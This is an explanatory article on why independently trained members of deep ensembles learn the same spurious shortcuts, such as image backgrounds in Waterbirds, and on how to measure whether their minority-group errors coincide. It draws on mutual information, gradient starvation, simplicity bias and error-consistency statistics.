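# Why deep ensembles agree on shortcut errors, and how to train members that disagree

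## Shortcuts, ensembles and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task from the same data, each starting from different random weights. The user averages their predictions and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This works only if the networks make different mistakes, and they often make the same one. Suppose five networks learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which nearly every waterbird appears over water and nearly every landbird over land. They are then tested on a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest. If all five have learned to rely on the background, they will all predict "landbird", each with a probability of, say, 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. The answer is wrong, but the ensemble's output looks the same as it does for the many confident answers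 that are right.

### Shortcuts and minority groups

The background in this example is a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is used. The bird is the *core feature*, which defines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. Shortcuts also occur in data where nobody added them deliberately. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, which makes it less accurate on the untreated patients a diagnostic tool is meant for.

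The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, meaning the examples of a class for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images.

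Errors in a group that small barely change average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group by its share of the training set, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about 1.2 percentage points. They therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

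*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the *spurious ratio* to measure how closely a shortcut follows the label. This ratio is the share of examples in a dataset for which the shortcut predicts the true label. The Waterbirds training set has a ratio of 0.95. At 0.5, with two balanced classes, the shortcut carries no information about the label, and at 0 it is always wrong. A ratio of 1 is called *complete correlation*, where the training set has no minority examples and the shortcut alone predicts every label.

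Under partial correlation, the training data contain evidence against the shortcut. A network that used only the background would misclassify one in twenty Waterbirds training images, and training penalises those errors. But the standard network that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues made better use of the exceptions by labelling each training image with its group and minimising the loss on the worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6%.

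When the correlation is complete, there are no minority images to upweight. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background both label every training image correctly, along with any held-out image from the same source, so ordinary validation cannot distinguish them. More photographs of waterbirds on water would not help, because both classifiers label them the same way. The learning algorithm determines which rule the network learns, mostly through its simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest predictive feature.

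### How a deep ensemble is built

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights and tend to be harder to implement and slower to train. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one architecture, called *members* (five is the recommended default), each with its own random initial weights. Each member trains on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of its members' predicted probabilities. Members don't interact during training, so separate machines can train them at the same time. The original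 method also included an optional step, adversarial training, in which each member also trains on slightly perturbed inputs, but this helped only on some datasets.

The members therefore differ only in their random initial weights and the random order of their training data. Older ensembles, such as those of decision trees, often gave each member its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. They knew that members can be too alike. They cite Leo Breiman's bound on the error of a random forest, which rises as the trees become weaker or more correlated, and they list explicit decorrelation of the members as future work.

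The averaged prediction was meant to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% probability are right, and to spread its probabilities out on inputs unlike the training data. To test the second goal, ensembles trained on handwritten digits were shown letters of the alphabet. Their predictions on the letters became less certain as members were added, and did so faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a rival method that gets its variety by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Accuracy also improved. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%.

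They intended the system to answer when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise to hand the case to a person or a simpler model. Their evidence for this is good, but the unfamiliar inputs in their experiments belonged to classes that the networks had never seen. A letter doesn't neatly fit any of the rules that a digit classifier has learned, so the members can give different answers. (The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.) The gull in the forest is a different problem, because the training set contains both gulls and bamboo forests. Only the combination is rare or missing, and a member that relies on the background can apply the rule it has already learned.

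### What mutual information measures

The standard way to turn an ensemble's predictions into a measure of uncertainty uses entropy. For a prediction *p* that gives probability *p*ₖ to class *k*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, when each gets half. Now let *p*₁ to *p*_M be the predictions of M members for one input, and let *p̄* be their average. Then

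H(*p̄*) = (1/M) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which people interpret as *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning noise or ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove. The remainder, I, is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member. People interpret it as *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. "Disagreement" means this quantity unless another measure is named.

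Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members' predictions to *p̄*. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so mutual information is 0 exactly when all members predict the same distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of these divergences instead of their average, which for five members gives a number five times as large.

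Some worked values, for two classes and in nats:

| Members' probability for "landbird" | Total uncertainty | Members' average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, all 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Five members, four at 0.99 and one at 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Two members, 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Five members, all 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The top row is the gull. If one of the five members had disagreed, mutual information would have risen from 0 to 0.45, about two thirds of the maximum for two classes, so the measure is quite sensitive once any member has learned a different rule. The bottom row could be a photograph too blurred to show which bird it is. Total uncertainty is at its maximum, but mutual information is again 0 because the members agree that the image could be either bird.

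These formulas don't use the true label. If the gull were a sparrow and the five predictions stayed the same, every number in the top row would also stay the same, even though the answer would now be correct. Mutual information measures only differences between members, so it doesn't reveal an error that they all share. Total uncertainty is also close to 0 here, so a rule that defers to a human below 90% confidence would accept the answer.

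The problem is which models the ensemble contains, not the formula. Someone who thought "go by the bird" and "go by the background" equally plausible, and put one classifier of each kind into the formula, would get the third row for the gull and a strong warning. Lee and colleagues argue that when the data cannot separate several rules, belief should cover all of them, and varying the random seed often fails to produce members that cover them. On Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds from which they removed the minority groups to make the correlation complete, an ordinary ensemble of two members had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Using some labelled test-like images to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%, so evidently neither member had learned to go by the bird.

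Theory supports treating an ensemble's mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, but only under conditions that a shortcut can break. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) split that uncertainty into a part due to which training examples were collected and a part due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures the second part, which was the larger one in their experiments, and they use this to explain why ensembles work as well as they do. Their proof that the combined estimate approaches the correct Bayesian value assumes, among other things, that the model family contains the true model and that the data identify a single set of parameters. The second assumption fails when bird and background are completely correlated in the training data, because parameters that encode either one can fit the data equally well.

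Ensembles that learn shortcuts can still disagree. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, with each class's images tinted in its own colour, and then showed them untinted zeros. When the tint was a strong enough cue, the members contradicted each other while each was almost fully confident, and mutual information was close to its maximum. Results for ensembles trained on plain digits were much more mixed. The disagreement probably arose because the zeros had no tint, so each member had to extrapolate without the cue it had learned. In the gull photograph, the cue is present but misleading. Wimmer and colleagues also note that shortcut learning can occur without conflict if all the members settle on the same mapping.

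### The datasets

Experimenters have to know which images the shortcut gets wrong to find out whether members share an error, so much of the research uses image datasets with a labelled or planted shortcut. Besides Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues use CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and a standard network averaged 94.8% accuracy but reached only 41.1% on its worst group.

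The suffix "CC" marks the completely correlated versions that Lee and colleagues made by deleting minority groups from the training data. CelebA-CC consists of four tasks built on pairs of attributes other than hair colour and gender, such as a slightly open mouth as the label and lipstick as the shortcut, so its scores are not comparable with those for hair colour.

The MNIST-CIFAR collages join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. In testing, the photograph determines the label and the digit is random. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), who introduced the training method D-BAT in *Agree to Disagree*, call these images dominoes and report that a standard network scores 50.0% on the test images, as would a network that used only the digit. A four-way version arranges a digit, a house number,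 an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph in a square, and all four predict the label during training.

Two further datasets have no deliberately planted shortcut. Camelyon17 contains image patches of lymph-node tissue, which the model must classify as tumour or normal. The test patches come from a hospital that contributed no labelled training images. Anything peculiar to the training hospitals' images could serve as a shortcut, but no label marks the patches where it would lead to a wrong classification. Office-Home has 65 categories of objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues train on the product pictures and clip art and test on the real-world photographs.

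## Why independently trained members learn the same shortcut

Members of a deep ensemble usually learn the same rule because they share the data, the architecture and the optimiser, which mostly determine the feature a network prefers. A new random seed changes only the starting weights and the order of the training images. If the seed determined whether a network learned to classify by the bird or by the background, most ensembles would contain both kinds of network, and these would disagree on the gull in the forest.

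### Shared and varying error

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. Write member *m*'s error on one input as

*e*ₘ = *b* + *d*ₘ

where *b* is the average error over all possible seeds and *d*ₘ is this member's departure from that average. If the departures have variance *v* and the seeds are independent, the expected squared error of an average of M members is

*b*² + *v*/M

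Adding members shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Suppose every member assigns a probability of about 0.01 to the gull being a waterbird, when the right answer is 1. Then *b* is −0.99, *v* is close to 0, and the squared error is 0.98 whether the ensemble has one member or five hundred.

Now suppose that, depending on the seed, a member is equally likely to give the gull 0.99 or 0.01. Then *b* is −0.5 and *v* is 0.24, and increasing the ensemble from one member to five cuts the expected squared error from 0.49 to 0.30. Five members would include both kinds 94% of the time, so the ensemble would nearly always show disagreement. Disagreement depends only on the departures *d*ₘ, not on *b*. Pagliardini and colleagues cite a more general result, the bias-variance-covariance decomposition, in which an ensemble's error falls as the covariance between its members falls.

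### A model with two weights

A logistic model small enough to work by hand shows how training can lead every seed to the same solution. Its two inputs are the shortcut and the core feature, in that order, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. Every training input is (3*y*, *y*), so both features always match the label's sign, but the shortcut is three times as large. The model computes *z*, the sum of the inputs weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, and gives class +1 the probability σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An example's *margin*, *y* times *z*, is positive when the model is right, and σ(margin) is the probability given to the true class.

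Each step of gradient descent on the usual log loss adds to the weights a multiple of

σ(−margin) × *y* × (3*y*, *y*) = σ(−margin) × (3, 1)

The label cancels because *y*² = 1, so every example pushes the weights in the same direction, (3, 1), and the order of the data makes no difference. Starting near zero, the weights become (3G, G), where G is the sum of the pushes so far. The training examples are all majority examples, so each has a margin of 3 × 3G + G = 10G. A minority example has the shortcut reversed, (−3*y*, *y*), so its margin is −9G + G = −8G. As G grows, the model becomes more confident in both its correct predictions on the training data and its wrong predictions on minority examples.

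When the majority margin reaches 5, G is 0.5 and the model assigns 99.3% probability to each training example's true class. The minority margin is then −4, so the model assigns about 98% probability to the wrong class for a minority image.

Different seeds barely change this. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, then for a given G the minority margin has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10, or about 0.03. The probability of the wrong class varies by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the mutual information between members is around 0.00001 nats. A member would classify the minority image correctly only if it started more than 120 standard deviations from the typical value. The weights (0, 5) also give every training example a margin of 5, and they classify the minority examples correctly. Gradient descent doesn't reach them from a small start because it only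 adds multiples of (3, 1).

The shortcut's contribution to the margin grows with the square of its size. A shortcut three times as large as the core feature gets three times the weight, and the model multiplies that weight by an input three times as large, so the shortcut contributes 9G to the margin and the core feature contributes G. If the two features were equally large, their contributions to the margin on a minority example would cancel, and the starting weights would determine each member's prediction. Members trained from different seeds would then give different answers, though only with probabilities close to one half.

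Deep networks differ from this linear model in at least three ways. A photograph doesn't come with one number for "bird" and another for "background", so a deep network has to construct both features from pixels, and one may be much harder to construct than the other. A deep network's loss also has many separate low points, including some where the network relies on the bird, so different seeds could in principle reach different solutions, whereas the linear model reaches the same one from every seed. Finally, the linear model always gives the core feature some weight, but a deep network may ignore it completely.

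### How the shortcut gets ahead early in training

The linear model nevertheless describes the start of training fairly well for some networks. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) build on an earlier proof that a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model during its first training steps. They treat each input as the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and random noise, with the features at right angles to one another. They prove that, in this phase, each feature's contribution to the network's output grows in proportion to training time. For the core feature, the rate of growth is proportional to its squared magnitude times the share of examples in its class. For the shortcut, the rate is proportional to its squared magnitude times the difference between how often it appears in that class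 and in the other.

With two balanced classes and a spurious ratio *r*, the shortcut's early advantage is the square of its size relative to the core feature, times (2*r* − 1). If the shortcut is three times as large, the advantage is 9 to 1 under complete correlation, the same as in the logistic example. At the Waterbirds ratio of 0.95, where one image in twenty is an exception, it is 8.1 to 1, only a tenth lower.

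The theorem holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so it applies to nearly every seed. A second theorem covers a slightly later point in training and replaces magnitude with a noise-to-signal ratio, which is how much a feature varies from image to image relative to its size. For majority examples, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about √2 times the shortcut's ratio divided by the core feature's. If a background's ratio is a tenth of a bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14, on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1. This theorem assumes that minority groups are a vanishing share of a large dataset, and both theorems assume a squared-error loss. Yang and colleagues also trained a deeper network, a small convolutional one, on coloured digits, and for the first two epochs its output depended almost entirely on the colour.

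### Why the core feature doesn't catch up

Learning the shortcut first may keep the network from also learning the bird. In the logistic example, each weight update is scaled by σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 once the margin reaches 5. By then the examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The shortcut produced most of that margin, so the core weight has grown only to 0.5. Without the shortcut, it would have had to reach 5 to produce the same margin.

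This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights, trained with cross-entropy and a small penalty on weight size. These assumptions are restrictive, so much of their argument depends on their experiments.

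In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer network on points in a plane that formed two interlocking, curved classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, batch normalisation, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

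They also trained a standard network ten times on the CelebA hair-colour task. Worst-group accuracy averaged 40.35%, with a standard deviation of only 1.68 points between runs, so no run came close to escaping the gender shortcut. (Runs with equal accuracy could still fail on different portraits, which only a comparison of their individual predictions would show.)

If starvation is the cause, keeping the gradient from vanishing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on weights with one on the size of the network's outputs. This discourages the network from reaching the large margins at which examples stop contributing to the gradient. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The result supports their account, although it required a modified version of the penalty with four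 settings to tune. On a coloured-digit task, where the colour usually indicates the wrong label at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, but they tuned the method for this task using the test conditions.

The networks trained with spectral decoupling had still learned to use colour. When the experimenters removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, accuracy was 9.4%, the same as for a standard network. But they had also learned the digit shapes, and were less confident about colour. In an ensemble, a change like this would make every member use both features, which could correct a shared error without making the members differ more.

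### What makes one feature simpler than another

A feature's magnitude measures its advantage in a linear model, but it doesn't explain why a network relies on a digit rather than a photograph of a car. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature alone. Their simplest feature needs one threshold, with one class below it and the other above. In a "5-slab" feature the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

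In one set of experiments, simple and complex features each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling a feature's values between examples tested whether a trained network relied on it. The score measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the score to about 0.5. Shuffling all the others left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks could still learn the complex features when the simple one was removed.

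The same thing happened with collages of digits and photographs. Four large image networks dropped to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were shuffled, but stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so it could learn them.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many pure-noise inputs. After training, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their starting values. The probability that this fails, over random starting weights and training samples, approaches zero as the number of inputs grows.

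Their experiments varied much more than the seed:

| What they changed | Effect on reliance on the simplest feature |
|---|---|
| Optimiser (SGD, Adam, RMSProp) | None |
| Activation function (three ReLU variants, tanh) | None |
| Dropout and weight penalty | None |
| Scale of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the usual | None |
| Starting from a network that already used the slabs | Reduced |

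The result in the last row required a starting point far from anything a random seed provides. Networks that started from a blend of random weights and weights from a slab-trained network still learned to rely only on the linear feature when at least half of the blend was random. Even networks that started from the pure slab solution picked up the linear feature during training.

Their test of ensembles used two datasets. In the first, every feature was an equally simple 5-slab. Independently trained networks relied on different features, and each reached only about 75% accuracy because the training set was small. Combining five networks raised accuracy by roughly 15%, and combining ten raised it by roughly 20%. In the second dataset, one linear feature was so noisy that it could give at most 75% accuracy, while the more complex 7-slab features predicted the label perfectly. Every network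 used the noisy linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%. Random seeds can therefore produce useful variety only among features that are about equally easy to learn, whereas a shortcut is a problem precisely when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

### Do the same preferences appear across seeds and architectures?

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. In a real photograph, nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise an object such as a gull. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because "feature" had no general definition. They give a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden layer.

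In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) avoid the need for a definition by testing which cues networks learn. Their training images contain several cues that all predict the label perfectly, and their test images contain every combination of those cues, so each network's answers show which cue it has learned. They trained three quite different architectures (a plain feedforward network, a convolutional ResNet and a Vision Transformer), each from ten random starts. In the first dataset, the cues were the colour, scale, shape and orientation of simple figures.

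All three architectures preferred colour. With three classes, a network that uses only colour should score 100% when colour defines the label and 33.3% when any other cue does. The feedforward network and the transformer came close to these scores. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Results varied little between random starts. When colour was removed from the set of predictive cues, the networks preferred scale instead of using the remaining cues more evenly.

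The networks' preference among cues was weaker on photographs of faces. They favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order held for every architecture, though the feedforward network's results varied somewhat more between runs. No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, so they were probably also using unlabelled features of the photographs. One cue therefore may not dominate in natural images as completely as colour did. Where several cues are similar in difficulty, members may well mix them in different proportions.

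To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest ResNet that could fit its labels with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, and a network with 273,000 still couldn't fit orientation. They connect this to theoretical findings that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. On this view, colour solutions take up most of the space that each seed samples from.

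Researchers tested the idea by training networks to use one particular cue, then disturbing the weights and retraining on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Those that used shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. The results don't fit the idea perfectly, because shape solutions withstood larger disturbances than scale solutions despite being more complex, and a parameter count is only a rough measure of complexity. But colour ranked first and orientation last on every measure.

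### Architecture or gradient descent?

If simple solutions are common because of how a network turns weights into functions, the bias toward them should depend on the architecture. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. Most networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They had an algorithm design a new curve instead. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on separate validation images. Each round began with new random weights, so the curve had to work for more than one seed.

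The researchers used a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph collages. Networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digit and scored 10% on the photographs, which is chance. The researchers then designed one activation function using validation images where only the photograph predicted the label, and another using images where only the digit did. The first shifted the network's preference towards the photograph, and the second towards the digit. They didn't change the training data or the use of gradient descent, so gradient descent by itself doesn't force a network to take the simplest feature.

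This seems to conflict with the finding by Shah and colleagues that the activation function makes no difference, but they compared only standard functions, and the designed ones can be far more irregular. Even with them, accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on photographs with unambiguous labels, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features. The course of training evidently matters too, as starvation and the early-phase theorems suggest.

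For a deep ensemble, moving the bias from the optimiser to the architecture changes little, because the members share both. An ensemble with one network of each designed kind ought to disagree about the collages. But to design the photograph curve, Teney and colleagues needed labelled images in which the digit no longer predicted the label, and someone whose data are completely correlated has no such images. Simply mixing standard architectures is easier, but the three that Scimeca and colleagues compared all ranked the cues in the same order. (Architecture matters in a different way once a training method forces members apart.)

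### When the training set contains minority images

Suppose that one in twenty training examples in the logistic model has its shortcut reversed. The model still learns the shortcut first, and at its worst gives these minority examples a probability of about 86% for the wrong class. Their large errors keep their gradients large while the majority's gradients fade. Once the majority margin passes about 3, the minority's combined gradient on the shortcut weight exceeds the majority's, and that weight begins to fall. With enough training, the model classifies both groups correctly, because it can fit all the data with two weights only by relying mainly on the core feature.

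A deep network can also fit the exceptions by memorising them. Shah and colleagues saw something like this when they gave networks a linear feature that was right 95% of the time and slab features that were always right. The networks fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples but scored only about 95% on new ones. They had fitted most of the exceptions without learning any of the slabs, and trying 180 combinations of training settings didn't change this.

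You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where this happens inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Their ResNet-50 had the following accuracy in each group:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 47.83% | 35.68% |
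| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is at most 1.4 points for the majority groups and more than 12 for the minority groups. The network's channels are its individual image filters. Setting to zero the one, two or three channels that a group's loss depended on most shifted training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and by no more than 2.15 in the majority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels stored details of particular training images rather than a general way to recognise birds.

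That evidence is suggestive, but the effect is modest. This network had fitted only about half of the landbirds on water to begin with, whereas the standard network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. The groups are also so small that single images affect the percentages noticeably. Among the 56 waterbirds on land, one image changes the result by 1.8 percentage points.

Minority images may therefore lead every member to learn something about the bird, which would reduce the shared error, or each member may memorise the images, perhaps through different incidental details. Members that relied on different details could disagree about some new minority images while still relying mostly on the background. The tracing by You and colleagues was done within a single network, so it can't show whether two members memorise in the same way.

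## Testing whether an ensemble agrees on its minority-group errors

Two members with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If each misclassifies 65% of the waterbirds on land, they could miss exactly the same photographs, or each could miss many that the other gets right. Disagreement would mark many of the errors only in the second case. The small gain from choosing the better of two ordinary members on Waterbirds-CC doesn't show whether their errors overlap, because accuracy doesn't identify the photographs each member got wrong. Testing for agreement requires comparing the members' predictions image by image within each group.

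### The procedure

The test needs labelled images from every group. When the correlation is complete, the tester has to collect minority images or make them by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. The tester then sorts the images by label and shortcut value, runs every member on all of them, and reports four results for each group:

1. The accuracy of each member and of the averaged prediction.
2. The share of images that every member gets wrong.
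3. The average disagreement on the ensemble's errors and on its correct answers.
4. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of disagreement as a detector of errors. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error has more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5.

A single AUROC for the whole test set can hide the members' agreement on minority-group errors. If most test images are majority examples, the AUROC can be high because disagreement ranks the few errors on those images well, even if it misses every error on the gulls in forests.

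Minority groups are often small, which limits how precise the results can be. *SAGE* (2026) lists 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set and 182 blond men in CelebA's. With 133 images, a measured error rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 73%.

### How many shared errors would chance produce?

Suppose two members each have error rate *e* on a group, and both are wrong on a share J of its images. At least one member is then wrong on 2*e* − J of the images. That share can't exceed 1, and J can't exceed *e*, so

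2*e* − 1 ≤ J ≤ *e*

If two members are each wrong on 65% of a group, they must both be wrong on at least 30% of it and could both be wrong on as much as 65%. (The lower limit is 0 when each member's error rate, *e*, is below one half.) If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on *e*², or about 42%, of the group. An observed overlap of 42% is therefore large, but no larger than chance would produce at that accuracy.

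The more members an ensemble has, the less likely they are to all misclassify the same image by chance. Five members that are each wrong on 65% of a group's images may have no error common to all five. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about 12% of the images.

The table compares two extremes for five members that are each 35% accurate on a two-class task. It assumes each member is almost fully confident, so disagreement depends only on how the votes split. The last column also assumes that every image is equally difficult.

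| | Identical errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All five members wrong | 65% | 12% |
| Any two members give different labels | 0% | 46% |
| Ensemble accuracy | 35% | 24% |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Independent errors make the ensemble less accurate here because each member is wrong more often than right, so combining their votes usually strengthens the wrong answer. When the ensemble is right, the vote is usually close, while many of its errors are four to one or unanimous. Members therefore disagree more on correct answers than on errors, and the AUROC falls below 0.5. Because the AUROC can be low even when members differ a great deal, the tester also needs the joint error rate.

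### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* to correct for chance. It compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often independent classifiers of the same accuracy would be. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected overlap is

c_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If c_obs is the observed overlap, error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

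κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the classifiers share as many errors as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. For two members that are each 35% accurate on the group, c_exp is 0.545. If both are wrong on 60% of the group, each is wrong alone on another 5%, so c_obs is 0.90 and κ is 0.78. If both are wrong on only 30%, the minimum possible at this accuracy, κ is −0.54.

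*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive interpretation of κ. For two equally accurate classifiers, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. A κ of 0.78 corresponds to copying 78% of responses. When accuracies differ, the maximum κ is below 1. If one member is 35% accurate and another is 55% accurate, one must be right and the other wrong on at least a fifth of the images, so their κ can't exceed 0.61.

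κ is uninformative when a member misclassifies every minority image, which is the case that matters most for shortcuts. If both members do so, c_exp is 1 and the formula divides by zero. If only one does, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. The tester should therefore report the joint error rate alongside κ, and give a confidence interval for κ. Klein and colleagues obtain one by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement, recalculating κ each time, and taking the central 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. With 133 images, it would be roughly 0.35 wide if the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

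The tester also has to calculate κ within each group. Suppose two members are 97% accurate on majority images and 35% accurate on minority images, with equal numbers of each, and that their errors are independent within both groups. κ over all the images is 0.43 because both members do much worse on the minority images. That shows a shared weakness, but they would still label 46% of the minority images differently.

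Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet and found that their errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. The highest error consistency was κ = 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different design family. They also tested images that combined one object's shape with another's misleading texture. On these, κ was 0.711 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, but only 0.331 between people. They concluded that such networks may make less effective ensembles than one would like. The networks differed in architecture but had all learned from the same photographs, which fits Scimeca and colleagues' finding that three architectures preferred the same cues.

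### Misleading shortcuts and missing shortcuts

A test image can contain a misleading shortcut, such as a forest behind a gull, or no shortcut, such as a blank background behind the gull. An ensemble's members may agree on one kind of image and disagree on the other, so the tester should report results for the two kinds separately.

The experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, in which ensembles trained on tinted digits classified untinted zeros, tested what happens when the shortcut is missing. The tint was red for the digits 1 to 3, green for 4 to 6 and blue for 7 to 9. The researchers also tried a less conspicuous shortcut, a single coloured pixel in the top-left corner, and added each shortcut to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They measured accuracy on the familiar digits without the colours as well:

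| Training shortcut | Accuracy on familiar digits | Members' predictions on zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Varied confidence and disagreement |
| Tint, 50% of images | 95% | Some increase in conflict |
| Tint, 95% | 67% | Near-maximal disagreement at near-full confidence |
| Tint, 100% | 41% | The same, on virtually all images |
| Pixel, 50% | 87% | As varied as with no shortcut |
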